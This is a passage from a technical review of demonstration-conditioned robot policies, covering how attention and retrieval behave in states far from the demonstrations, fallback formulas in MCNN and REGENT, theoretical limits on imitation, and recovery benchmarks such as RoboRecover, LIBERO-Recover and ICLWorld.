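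Attention can also favor the wrong key because it is longer. If the keys are (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 0), and the query is identical to the first, their dot products with the query are 1.0 and 1.8, so softmax gives the second key 69% of the weight. This can happen even when current and expert states share an encoder, as they do in the demonstration transformer. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes a modified form of attention, warns that long keys can "steal attention globally". Trained models do use key length. When Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths between text sequences in a small language model, its prediction loss rose by 0.188.

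A common remedy for extreme scores is to normalise the lengths of queries and keys. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) scales both to length 1 and multiplies their dot product by a learned constant g. One weight can then be at most e^(2g) times another, which limits false confidence. Tao and colleagues list OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the language models that use this kind of normalisation. However, (1, 0.5) and (10, 5) now give identical weights, as the last column of the table shows. If far states did produce unusually long queries, the weights would no longer show it.

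*QUEST* normalises only the keys. This stops long keys from dominating, but long queries still make attention sharper, so an encoder that produces long queries in far states would give confident matches. A policy could instead check the query's length before normalising it. But length is an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar state, because an encoder can also map such a state to an ordinary-looking vector. The demonstration transformer's encoders contain normalisation layers, so its queries probably vary less in length than those in the table.

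The attention in Duan and colleagues' 2017 block-stacking policy scores each time step with u·tanh(q + c_i), where q is the query, u is a learned vector, c_i comes from the demonstration, and tanh squashes every coordinate to between −1 and 1. If all the coordinates of q are very large, tanh(q + c_i) is almost the same for every time step, so the weights become nearly equal and the policy averages over the whole demonstration. With dot-product attention, an extreme query usually puts nearly all the weight on one state instead.

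### What the published attention maps show

Chen and colleagues plotted the agent's attention during a maze run in which obstacles missing from the demonstration forced it to detour. Each row of the map is one of the agent's steps, and each column is one of the expert's. The heaviest weights lie near the diagonal, so the agent attended to early expert states early in its run and to later ones as it progressed. It kept its place in the demonstration while going around the obstacles. Eight more maps, from new mazes without obstacles, show the same pattern.

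The project page by Chen and colleagues also shows which expert states matched best in robot tasks where an object fell or the arm jittered. In videos of these tasks, they observed that attention was spread over several expert states when none matched exactly. This would be useful if it were consistent, but they did not measure how attention spreads as the robot's state gets farther from the demonstrated ones.

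The detour was also short. The obstacles were at most 1.35 units across in a 24-by-24 maze, and the agent could move up to one unit along each axis per step, so it could get around an obstacle without going far from the demonstrated path. A plain nearest-neighbour lookup on position would probably produce a diagonal there too. The colour scales on the eight obstacle-free maps end at around 0.1. If the plotted values are softmax weights, as their size suggests, the agent spread its attention over at least seven or eight expert states even when it was on the path, so the match summarises a stretch of the route.

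Chen and colleagues ran a test with starting positions farther from the demonstration but reported only success rates for it. Their attention maps therefore don't show whether attention in a far state stays on the right part of the route, spreads out, or concentrates on the wrong state.

### In-context learners outside their training range

Simpler experiments on *in-context learning* test the extrapolation more directly. In these experiments, a network receives a few example inputs and outputs, then predicts the output for a new input without changing its parameters. The examples correspond to demonstrated states and actions, and the new input to the query state.

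Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers to continue polynomials of degree one to six. Each prompt contained up to 41 points on a curve, and all inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1 during training. The task has an exact answer far outside that range, because two points determine a straight line everywhere, and ordinary least squares finds it.

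When the query moved far beyond the training range and the examples stayed inside it, the transformers' predictions first followed the curve and then flattened out at fixed values, whatever examples the prompt contained. For straight lines, Naim and colleagues also measured attention in the first layer. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores widened as the query moved out. Their *effective context size*, 1/Σw_i², equals n when n positions share the attention weight equally and 1 when a single position has all of it. It fell to about 1.8 when queries were drawn from a range nine times as wide as in training.

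Their analysis of a single simplified attention layer gives a possible reason. As the query grows towards plus infinity, some attention heads put all their weight on the query itself. Others put it all on the smallest number in the context, which is the one farthest from the query. (The demonstration transformer's query attends only to expert states, so it cannot attend to itself.)

It is less clear whether narrow attention causes the wrong predictions. Naim and colleagues flattened the attention of trained models and trained new models with flatter attention, and neither change removed the failure. However, they had measured the narrowing on queries outside the usual input range, and they tested these changes with larger coefficients and inputs inside that range, so the tests don't directly cover the case in which they saw attention narrow.

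The coefficient tests show how much the breadth of training matters. The table gives mean squared errors on straight lines with coefficients up to the size at the top of each column. It also includes a Gaussian kernel average of the example outputs for comparison.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer trained on −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer trained on −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
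| Transformer trained on −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Kernel average, no training | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 2.75 |

Training on a wider range made the failure start farther from the centre but reduced accuracy near it. Training on −100 to 100 gave errors above 2,000 throughout. The kernel average beat the narrowly trained transformer at 5 and 10 because its predictions scale with the example outputs. This doesn't show that it would do better on far queries, since the inputs here stayed in range.

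The failure can also occur when inputs are no larger than those in training. Naim and colleagues trained another model on inputs from 0 to 1 and tested it on inputs from −1 to 0, which have the same magnitudes. Its error rose sharply as soon as inputs fell below 0. A robot's far state may likewise combine ordinary values in an unfamiliar way, and a check for extreme coordinates would then miss it. The problem also appeared with ten-dimensional inputs and nonlinear functions. Tripling the input range raised the normalised error from 0.23 to 0.77, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

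*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) derives a similar sensitivity mathematically, for a model trained on inputs with one fixed covariance. With a single input variable, its formula for the error, relative to always answering zero, reduces to

(1 − r)^(2L),

where r is the variance of the test inputs divided by that of the training inputs and L is the number of layers. At r = 1 the error is zero. At r = 2 the model does no better than answering zero, and at r = 3 a four-layer model does 256 times worse. The trained layers apply a correction scaled for the old variance, and at r = 3 each layer overshoots and doubles the error left by the one before. Training on many different covariances encourages the model to learn a more general method.

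Variety in training can produce generalisation, at least to new tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten variables. They drew each function's weight vector from a cap on a sphere, so a wider cap meant more varied tasks. When the cap extended less than about 120° from its centre, the models did well inside it and worse outside. Beyond that angle, they did about equally well on the whole sphere, including directions absent from training. With noisy examples, the threshold rose to about 135°.

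This result weakens the pessimistic conclusion drawn from the polynomial experiments, but Goddard and colleagues changed the function and always drew the inputs from the same distribution. For a policy, this corresponds to learning a new task in familiar states. A robot that has drifted away from its demonstration is still doing the same task, but in an unfamiliar state.

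## What the policy does when the match says nothing

A policy has to output an action at every step, even when no demonstrated state resembles the current one. The policy's *fallback* is whatever determines the action when the match carries little information. In most of the designs covered so far, the fallback is a side effect of the architecture.

The policy has three common fallbacks. A nearest-neighbour rule copies an expert action into a state where it does not apply. A kernel average, or attention that has spread across the demonstration, blends expert actions that have little to do with each other. A trained network can also output an action that no expert took, either by extrapolating from the current state or by repeating a behaviour it learned in training, such as reaching for the closest block.

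Only the network can produce actions outside the range that the expert demonstrated. In the straight-path example, it could move the agent down towards the path, but it could just as well move the agent further up.

Behavior learned in training can be useful. It probably explains why RICL partly succeeded when Liu and colleagues gave it randomly chosen frames, since the policy still had the written instruction, the current camera image and a large pretrained model to interpret both. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, demonstrations of a different task were enough to override such behavior.

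### An explicit handover

In most networks, the influence of the demonstrations is hard to separate from the network's own contribution. Two related designs separate them with a formula. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, introduced the formula for policies that learn a single task. Their memory-consistent network, or MCNN, outputs

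π(s) = e^(−λd) · a′ + (1 − e^(−λd)) · L · σ(f(s)).

Here d is the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state, a′ is the expert's action at that stored state, and f is an ordinary neural network. The function σ squashes the network's output to between −1 and 1, and L rescales it. The constant λ sets how quickly the policy shifts from a′ to the network's output as d grows. At λ = 0 the policy only copies, and at very large λ it is almost an ordinary network. MCNN typically stores about a tenth of the demonstrated states, which a clustering method picks to spread across the data.

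REGENT applies the same rule to many environments. Its network is a transformer that reads the 19 nearest demonstrated states along with their actions and rewards. With λ = 10 and distances scaled to run from 0 to 1, control passes to the network quickly:

| Scaled distance | Weight on the copied action | Weight on the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.1 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
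| 0.2 | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

A distance of 1 is still within the range found among the demonstrations, so the network determines the action well before the agent reaches a far state. REGENT caps the distance at 1, so the weights stop changing beyond that point.

MCNN reduces the weight on the copied action more slowly as distance grows. With its usual λ = 0.1, the copied action keeps at least half of the weight until the distance reaches about 7, in units where each coordinate of the state has a standard deviation of 1. If a state had 40 independent coordinates, two random states would be about 9 units apart in Euclidean distance, and the copied action would still have 41% of the weight, so an irrelevant action can make up a large share of the output.

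For continuous actions, the formula can also recreate the obstacle problem. If the copied action steers left and the network's action steers right, with equal weight on each, the robot drives straight ahead. For discrete actions, REGENT blends probabilities, so the policy takes one action or the other. If it always took the most probable of Atari's 18 actions, it would take the copied action whenever the scaled distance was below about 0.065, regardless of the network's output. *RICL* (2025) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, whose actions consist of several tokens. It mixes each token separately, so an action could in principle take one token from the copied action and the next from the network.

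REGENT has a default for discrete actions. As the distance grows, it shifts probability from the copied action to the alternatives, until every action is equally likely at a distance of 1. But at that distance, this part of the policy has only 0.005% of the weight, so the default has almost no effect.

### How well the network does

REGENT's network does better than copying in most of the new environments that resemble its training environments. Sridhar and colleagues report that REGENT, without further training, averaged 0.60 on the same eight Atari and Metaworld environments where Retrieve and Play averaged 0.47. The gain depends on the number of demonstrations. On the task of picking an object from a bin, REGENT scored 0.31 with 25 demonstrations and 0.67 with 100, while Retrieve and Play scored 0.33 with both.

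Without the formula that mixes the copied action with the network's output, REGENT acted like a random agent in unseen environments. This is surprising because the formula already gives the network over 99% of the weight at a scaled distance of 0.5. One possible explanation is that successful episodes stay close enough to the demonstrations for the copied action to still have a large influence. Sridhar and colleagues favour another, that mixing makes training easier because the network only has to learn a correction to the copied action. They give no scores for this test and do not say whether they retrained the network without mixing, so the test cannot separate the two explanations. Under either one, the result gives no reason to trust the network where the copied action has no influence.

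The network lowered performance on two simulated robot bodies that were not used in training. The table shows the range of scores with 25 to 100 demonstrations, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert.

| | Retrieve and Play | REGENT | REGENT after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.08–0.10 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.19–0.34 |
| Hopper | 0.21–0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.12 |

After fine-tuning on the new demonstrations, REGENT did better than copying on HalfCheetah but still worse on Hopper. An unfamiliar body may not fully explain the poor results, since REGENT also scored only 0.05 on Walker and 0.17 on Ant, both legged robots it had trained on.

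Other results point to patterns learned in training. REGENT receives the retrieved states in order of closeness, and it did clearly worse on new Atari games when they were shuffled or reversed. The network has evidently learned to use a state's position in the list. Position shows which state is closest but not how close it is, and the list has a first entry even when every demonstration is far away. Sridhar and colleagues also stopped training after one pass over the data, because further training made the network worse at using its context. It plausibly came to rely more on what it had memorised.

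MCNN's results are more consistently positive. Sridhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot hand with 25 human demonstrations per task. The table gives the total reward for MCNN with a small standard network and the same settings throughout.

| Task | Copying the nearest action | Behaviour cloning | MCNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning a pen | 1,982 | 1,845 | 3,285 |
| Hammering a nail | −66 | −11 | 262 |
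| Opening a door | −25 | −53 | −5 |
| Moving a ball | −4.7 | −5.2 | −4.7 |

MCNN did much better on the pen and hammer tasks. On the other two tasks, all three methods scored below zero. With 5,000 demonstrations from a trained policy, MCNN beat both alternatives on all four tasks. But none of these scores separates states near the demonstrations from states far away, so the gains may come mainly from better actions near the demonstrations.

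### What the coverage bounds guarantee

Both designs have a bound that depends on d*, the distance from the *most isolated state* to its nearest stored state. For REGENT, the loss over H steps is again at most min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λd*))}.

The proof compares two policies with REGENT's form but different network parameters. Given the same state and demonstrations, both copy the same action with the same weight. They can differ only in the network's share, so the probability that they choose different actions is at most 1 − e^(−λd*). If the expert also has REGENT's form, this bound limits REGENT's error at each step in the states the expert visits. The standard argument for compounding error then multiplies that error by H².

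The bound is informative only if 1 − e^(−λd*) is below 1/H. For H = 100 and λ = 10, this limits d* to about 0.001, where the network has 1% of the weight. The guarantee therefore covers only a policy that copies almost all the time, and it gives no information about the fallback.

Better coverage would not change this, because the factor H² already covers the case where the policy could lose all remaining reward after it first leaves the expert's path. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how well the policy acts in far states. MCNN's bound has the same structure, with an additional factor for the number of actions and the scale L.

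The MCNN paper states its assumption that the formula can represent the expert's policy, which it calls *realizability*. REGENT's proof relies on the same assumption without stating it. The assumption is demanding. If MCNN copies an action of 0.8 from a state one unit away, with λ = 0.1 and L = 1, its output must lie between 0.63 and 0.82. The formula therefore cannot represent an expert who reverses a motor from 0.8 to −0.8 within that distance.

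REGENT has the same difficulty with discrete actions. If the expert's action differs from the copied one at a scaled distance of 0.01, REGENT takes the copied action about 90% of the time, but the formula in the bound allows an error of less than 10%.

MCNN's experiments suggest that the assumption matters in practice. According to the theory, adding stored states can only improve the guarantee, because it shrinks d*. But performance peaked when MCNN stored 10–20% of the data, then fell towards that of plain copying as it stored more. Each additional stored state restricts the network further, and eventually this probably excludes good actions.

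Far from every stored state, the restriction no longer applies, and MCNN can output any action between −L and L, the range to which Sridhar and colleagues scale the expert's actions. The agent ten units above its path can therefore move down toward the path or up away from it. The limit rules out impossibly large commands but allows both correct and harmful ones within the range.

### Why the demonstrations leave the action open

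The demonstrations do not show what to do in these states, so a better network alone would not solve the problem. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, point out that the expert's policy is "not uniquely defined" outside the states that the expert visits. Because the expert never reaches other states, changing the expert's policy there would not affect the recordings or the expert's performance.

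In the straight-path example, one expert might respond to a displacement by moving down to the path at once, another might move right first and come down near the goal, and a third might stop and wait for help. All three produce the same demonstration. A real demonstrator would presumably do something definite at (2,10), but the recording does not show what. More recordings from the same starting point would not show it either, and low error on held-out demonstrations is compatible with all three responses.

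A policy's behaviour off the path therefore depends on something other than these demonstrations, such as the choice of distance, the network's architecture or data from other tasks. Training on many tasks helps because, if other demonstrations show experts approaching a path from above, the network can learn that behaviour and apply it to the new task. This still assumes that the tasks are alike, but there is at least evidence for that assumption.

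Luo and colleagues show how much the choice of assumption matters. They trained a network to estimate the *value* of each state, meaning how quickly the expert would reach the goal from there. Their policy then searched near the cloned action for one that would lead to a high-value state. Without the search, the policy succeeded 66.8% of the time on a simulated pick-and-place task. Adding the search reduced success to 48.5% when the value network extrapolated freely, but raised it to 75.7% when they trained the network to give lower values to states farther from the demonstrations. All three results used the same 100 demonstrations of the task.

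The favourable assumption was that states on the expert's path are better than those beside it. It suits tasks where returning to the path is possible and useful, but would work poorly if an obstacle now blocked the path.

### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

A roughly correct guess may not be good enough, even in an unfamiliar state only slightly off the path. Simchowitz and colleagues show this by constructing two systems that need opposite corrections but produce identical demonstrations.

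The construction has an adjustable parameter, and one choice of it gives the following systems. The state is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the action is a pair (u, v). A prime marks the value at the next step.

- System 1: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v
- System 2: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u and y′ = 0.2y + v

The expert for system 1 uses u = −1.4x − 0.6y and v = 0.6x. The expert for system 2 uses u = 0.9x − 0.6y and v = 0. In its own system, each expert brings x to zero in one step and shrinks y by 80%.

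Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts then output u = −0.6y and v = 0, x stays at zero, and y shrinks in the same way. The recordings are identical, so no learning method can tell from them which system it is in. The experts differ only in how they respond to nonzero x, which the demonstrations never show.

Suppose a small error moves x away from zero. An imitator that matches the expert on the demonstrated states and is smooth behaves approximately like u = ax − 0.6y, where the coefficient a fills in the missing response to x. Each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2. To shrink the error, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in system 1 and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system 2, so no single value works for both.

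The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the error grow by 15% per step in either system. After 50 steps, the error is about a thousand times larger. Copying the action from the nearest demonstrated state amounts to a = 0. The error then grows by 40% per step in system 1 and shrinks by 10% in system 2.

Both systems settle on their own if the policy does nothing (u = v = 0). System 1 settles because y pushes x back whenever x drifts. The demonstrated action, u = −0.6y, cancels that push. The expert can safely cancel it because the expert also corrects x directly. An imitator that learns only the demonstrated action cancels the push without correcting x, so nothing brings x back when it drifts.

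A learner could imitate these linear experts perfectly along the demonstrated line and never leave it. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a separate region of starting states, where the expert's action follows a curve that a finite set of recordings cannot determine exactly. Small errors there push x away from zero. For the full construction, they prove that the loss can grow at least in proportion to 1.05^H, a factor of about 130 over 100 steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

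The theorem assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions and cannot experiment with it. It also assumes that the learner's policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same kind of randomness in every state. Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to any learning method, so methods that infer the expert's goals or are told how bad each outcome is also fail.

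A smooth attention policy meets these conditions if its only data are such demonstrations and its actions depend only on the current state. The demonstrations in its context don't help it distinguish the two systems, because they are the same in both. The theorem might not apply if the policy was also trained on other tasks that revealed how the real system works.

There are several other ways to avoid this failure. If the dynamics are known, the learner can consider only policies that keep the system stable. If the demonstrations spread in every direction around the path, they show the missing response, and plain behaviour cloning is enough. A policy can also use its recent history. In a simpler example with one state variable, the strength of the system's reaction is known but its direction is not. The policy can find the direction by comparing two successive states, and then cancel the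 error. It can also alternate between the two possible corrections, since one of them brings the error to zero.

Policies that commit to several actions at once, or whose randomness depends on the state, can also avoid the worst error growth. In a simulation of the difficult system, diffusion policies did better than standard behaviour cloning, and executing actions in blocks of four or eight helped further. These results come from a system that settles by itself. For systems that need constant control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, when the state has enough dimensions, there are some problems on which every type of policy that learns from the demonstrations alone fails, with errors that can double at each step.

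### Choosing a default in advance

In the same simulation, sending zero or random commands initially caused larger errors than the learned policies did. But those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches ended up doing better than every learned policy. In states far from every demonstration, a simple default can therefore be safer than a trained network's output.

In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) build such a default into the policy. Their policy imitates the expert near the demonstrations, but away from them it approaches a uniform distribution, in which every action is equally likely.

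The network's last layer describes each state with a set of periodic functions, and the policy treats the weights on these functions as uncertain. Before training, the weights average zero and have the same spread, so every state gets the same wide range of actions. Training shifts the weights and narrows their spread only for the patterns that occur in the demonstrations. A state with a very different pattern keeps roughly the original wide range. In a standard network, nothing determines the range for such a state.

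Palenicek and colleagues designed this default for exploration. After imitating the demonstrations, their policy continues to learn by trial and error, with a penalty for departing from what it first learned. In unfamiliar states, the uniform default makes this penalty encourage the agent to try different actions, whereas a standard network could tie it to arbitrary ones. In simulated manipulation, the uniform default clearly improved learning over a standard network on 6 of 11 tasks. They did not test whether random actions are safe for a robot that has finished learning.

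Whether random actions are acceptable depends on the robot and the task. They are acceptable in a simulator, where a failed attempt does little harm and the agent learns something from it. They may also do little harm in a system that damps out disturbances. They are dangerous for a car near a truck or a robot carrying a glass, and a legged robot that needs precise torques to balance would probably fall.

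Random actions are a slow way to recover, even where they are harmless. If the agent ten units above its path chose its horizontal and vertical movements uniformly between −1 and 1 at each step, its typical vertical displacement would take about 300 steps to reach ten units, and could as easily be upwards as downwards. Copying can do better when the actions at the edge of the data happen to point back towards the path, as they did when Pari and colleagues' robot opened cabinet doors.

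Doing nothing is often safer than acting at random, but its effect depends on what a zero command means. If an arm's commands are changes of position, a zero command holds it still. If they are motor torques, a zero command may let the arm drop under its own weight. A moving car that neither steers nor brakes continues towards whatever is ahead. A designer therefore has to choose the default for each machine, and some machines have no single command that is safe in every state.

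A default also has no effect if the network does not distinguish unfamiliar states from demonstrated ones. In XQCfD, the periodic functions receive the output of ordinary network layers rather than the state itself. If those layers map a state far from the demonstrations to nearly the same output as a demonstrated one, the policy imitates the expert there with full confidence.

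## Measuring performance away from the demonstrations

An ordinary success rate is a poor measure of performance in far states, because few test episodes reach one. Most tests start the robot close to where the demonstrations start, and a competent policy usually stays close. Suppose that 95% of episodes stay near the demonstrations and the policy completes 98% of those. Raising its success rate on the remaining episodes from 20% to 60% would raise its overall score only from 94.1% to 96.1%. With 500 test episodes, the margin of error on either score is about two points, so the test could easily miss this threefold difference.

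Ordinary tests can also fail to show whether a demonstration matters at all. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, built BPP, a policy that uses one complete demonstration throughout the episode. It completed 97.5% of standard LIBERO episodes, while a version given a written instruction instead of a demonstration completed 96.2%. Even when demonstrations change the average score, the average doesn't show in which states performance changed. *ICI-VLA* lists a robot model at 94.5% on LIBERO, and at 71.5% with retrieved demonstrations added in a simple way. The model might have become slightly worse everywhere, or much worse in states that the demonstrations didn't cover.

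A fair comparison has to put every policy in the same state, as two benchmarks from September 2026 do. Sorting ordinary episodes by how far they drifted doesn't achieve this, because each policy drifts into different states.

### RoboRecover

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected episodes in which a robot went off course, and they marked the point where the deviation had become stable. To rebuild that state, the simulator resets the scene and replays the recorded actions up to the marked point. The replay must put the gripper and objects within 2 mm of their recorded positions. The policy being tested then takes over, with the original instruction and the step count reset to zero.

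The test set has 200 states from LIBERO and 200 from RoboTwin, a simulated suite for two-armed robots. All the RoboTwin states came from policies' own failures. Policies rarely fail on LIBERO, so only 42 of the LIBERO states came from such failures. Another 127 came from episodes with random noise added to the early actions, and human operators steered the robot into the other 31.

| Platform and policy | Normal start | Deviated state | Drop in points |
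| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO: UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% | 50.8 |
| LIBERO: Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% | 45.7 |
| LIBERO: Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% | 42.8 |
| LIBERO: π₀.₅ | 94.2% | 64.4% | 29.8 |
| LIBERO: Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% | 44.9 |
| LIBERO: π₀ | 85.2% | 37.8% | 47.4 |
| RoboTwin: LingBot-VA | 83.8% | 59.5% | 24.3 |
| RoboTwin: Fast-WAM | 81.0% | 49.3% | 31.7 |
| RoboTwin: LingBot-VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% | 21.1 |
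| RoboTwin: X-VLA | 54.3% | 49.8% | 4.5 |
| RoboTwin: SmolVLA | 42.7% | 33.0% | 9.6 |
| RoboTwin: π₀.₅ | 34.5% | 32.6% | 1.9 |

The LIBERO score for π₀.₅ is based on five attempts per state, or 1,000 in all. Li and colleagues conclude that success from normal starts does not determine recovery. UnifoLM had the best normal score on LIBERO, but its recovery rate was 16.4 percentage points lower than that of π₀.₅ (95% interval 9.1 to 23.8). Normal scores are still informative about recovery. The rank correlation between the two is 0.83 on RoboTwin and 0.43 on LIBERO, where the normal scores are bunched near the top. Both correlations are rough estimates because each platform has only six policies.

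The size of the drops depends partly on how the researchers chose the states. Four of the six policies on each platform first made a combined 20 attempts at every candidate state, and the researchers kept only the states where 2 to 18 of those attempts succeeded. The scores therefore don't measure how often a policy recovers from a typical deviation.

Choosing states from policies' failures also biases the results against those policies. On RoboTwin, these policies recovered from their own failures in 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best alternative policy for each group succeeded in 58% to 70%. Still, the task could be finished from nearly all of the states, since at least one of the six policies succeeded from all but one of the 400. A human operator completed the task from 82% of a sample of 50 LIBERO states.

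Recovery also depended on the stage of the task. LingBot-VA succeeded in 86% of attempts when the robot was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in 22% when it was badly positioned while placing one.

Changing the starting scene is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Fast-WAM came last, with 51.5%, among four policies that another group had compared on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes, but it came second among the same four on RoboRecover's LIBERO states.

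### LIBERO-Recover

In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from 2,178 failures by robot policies on LIBERO tasks. They restored the simulator's saved state instead of replaying actions, then moved each loose object by up to 2 cm in each horizontal direction. Every policy made ten attempts per failure, five with the gripper fully open and five with it fully closed, for about 21,800 attempts in total. Each attempt could last up to 520 control steps.

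The researchers sorted the failures into four levels. At level 1, the robot only has to retry, for example after a missed grasp that left the object in place. At level 2, the object has moved and the robot must adapt its action. At level 3, the robot must first restore the object, for example by putting back a bowl that was knocked out of position. At level 4, the robot must clear something else out of the way. The table averages each policy's scores over LIBERO's four task suites, weighting the suites equally.

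| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.4% | 26.4% | 14.2% | 5.1% |
| π₀ | 46.8% | 23.9% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| π₀-FAST | 40.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Wan2-Policy | 17.8% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15.2% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97.1% from normal starts and 23.0% after failures. GR00T-N1.5 fell from 86.5% to 17.8% overall, and from 92.0% to 5.7% on the suite that tests spatial relations. The rankings changed, as they did on RoboRecover. Wan2-Policy beat GR00T-N1.5 by 14.4 points on normal episodes of the largest suite but trailed it by 5 points after failures.

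The decline across levels is more trustworthy than the exact scores. OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ score identically in seven of the sixteen combinations of suite and level, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues also retrained all six policies in a common framework, so the scores may not match those of the released models. Starting with a closed gripper adds another difficulty, because normal LIBERO episodes don't start that way.

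The levels don't measure distance either. A bottle lying on its side may be only a few centimetres from its usual position but need a different grasp, while a bowl that has slid much farther across the table may need only a longer reach.

The robot recovered less often as it executed more actions between observations, from 4 up to 32, even though executing actions in blocks is a common remedy for drift. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, errors grew more slowly when the policy committed to blocks of four or eight actions. Blocks may help a policy stay on course but delay its response once something has gone wrong.

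### What carries over to policies that consult demonstrations

Demonstrations affected the policies in the two benchmarks only through training. When acting, the policies take a written instruction and camera images, and some also take readings of the robot's own position.

The same testing method works for a demonstration-conditioned policy, since a researcher can rebuild the same states and supply a demonstration. The warning about normal starts also applies. The scores don't carry over, because a demonstration could raise them by showing how the scene should look or lower them by supplying a confident match to the wrong step.

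LIBERO-Recover provides weak evidence that giving a policy earlier frames from the episode as a reference helps it recover. OpenVLA-OFT recovered in 23.0% of attempts without changes, 25.4% after training on recordings of recoveries, and 26.8% when it had that training and also received earlier frames. GR00T-N1.5, however, did worse with the training and earlier frames than with the training alone.

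Patel and colleagues tested how two policies that consult a demonstration, BPP and ICRT, respond to a disturbance. Each policy had to copy one of 50 unfamiliar drawings from a single recording, with the board turned to a different angle. At step 60, the simulator restored the drawing to its state at step 30, erasing three seconds of work. They measured error as the average distance, in pixels, between the drawn and intended lines.

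| Policy | Error without disturbance | Error with disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BPP | 3.35 | 8.83 |
| ICRT | 5.07 | 15.54 |

BPP's attention jumped back to the part of the demonstration that matched the restored drawing, then moved forward again. ICRT keeps the whole episode in its context, including strokes that no longer exist, which may explain its larger increase. However, the restored drawing still matches part of the demonstration, so the policies had to find their place in it again rather than act in a state far from it. The demonstration transformer's disturbance tests, in parking mazes and on Meta-World, come closer to measuring performance in such states.

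### General-purpose models with demonstrations in context

Researchers can change the demonstrations given to a large language model without retraining it. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models this way, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models played tic-tac-toe, chess and an Atari game, solved crosswords, crossed a grid and controlled a simulated running cheetah. Their context held between 0 and 512 expert episodes, up to a million tokens. Each model played 100 test episodes per setting, all from starting states absent from its demonstrations.

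More demonstrations usually made little difference, with exceptions such as the Gemini models, which improved steadily on some versions of the grid task. On the cheetah task, one or two demonstrations helped most models, but more made them worse. Adding demonstrations should bring the nearest one closer to the test state, so these results suggest that coverage was not the main limit. But the added demonstrations also lengthened the context, which may have cancelled the benefit.

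Ruoss and colleagues also ran a control in which the test episode was the same one shown in the context. Every model except o1-mini did well when it could copy the recorded actions. The control allows a comparison between two points, a demonstration at distance zero and demonstrations at some unmeasured distance. This comparison can't separate the effect of distance from the difficulty of choosing actions without a recording to copy.

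A newer benchmark, *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating them. It tests six current models on 110 computer tasks and 50 simulated robot tasks. Each task has an arbitrary rule, such as which items to select or in what order to stack blocks. The model learns the rule from a video demonstration or a written description. It then acts in the demonstrated situation ("replay"), in a new instance of the task ("resample"), or in a redesigned environment ("relocate").

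The written rule serves as a control, because success would fall with both kinds of instruction if the new instances were simply harder. The table shows success on the 13 computer tasks that allowed a direct comparison.

| Model | Video, replay | Video, resample | Text, replay | Text, resample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 84.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
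| Qwen3.8-Max | 100.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.6% | 53.8% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.2% | 15.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

On average, success fell by 29.5 points with video and 1.3 points with text, so most of the loss came from moving away from the demonstration rather than from harder instances. The loss was much smaller in the two strongest models, which suggests that they had learned the rule while the others had largely copied what they saw. With only 13 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between the video and text drops is wide, from 9 to 49 points.

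On the robot tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded in 28% of runs with a video, and most failures had little to do with reading the demonstration. In a subset of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the rule correctly before acting but completed only 19.6% of the runs. In one run, it had the order of the blocks right but couldn't get the first one to settle into its box. A low score away from the demonstrations can reflect poor motor control rather than a poor match to the demonstrations.

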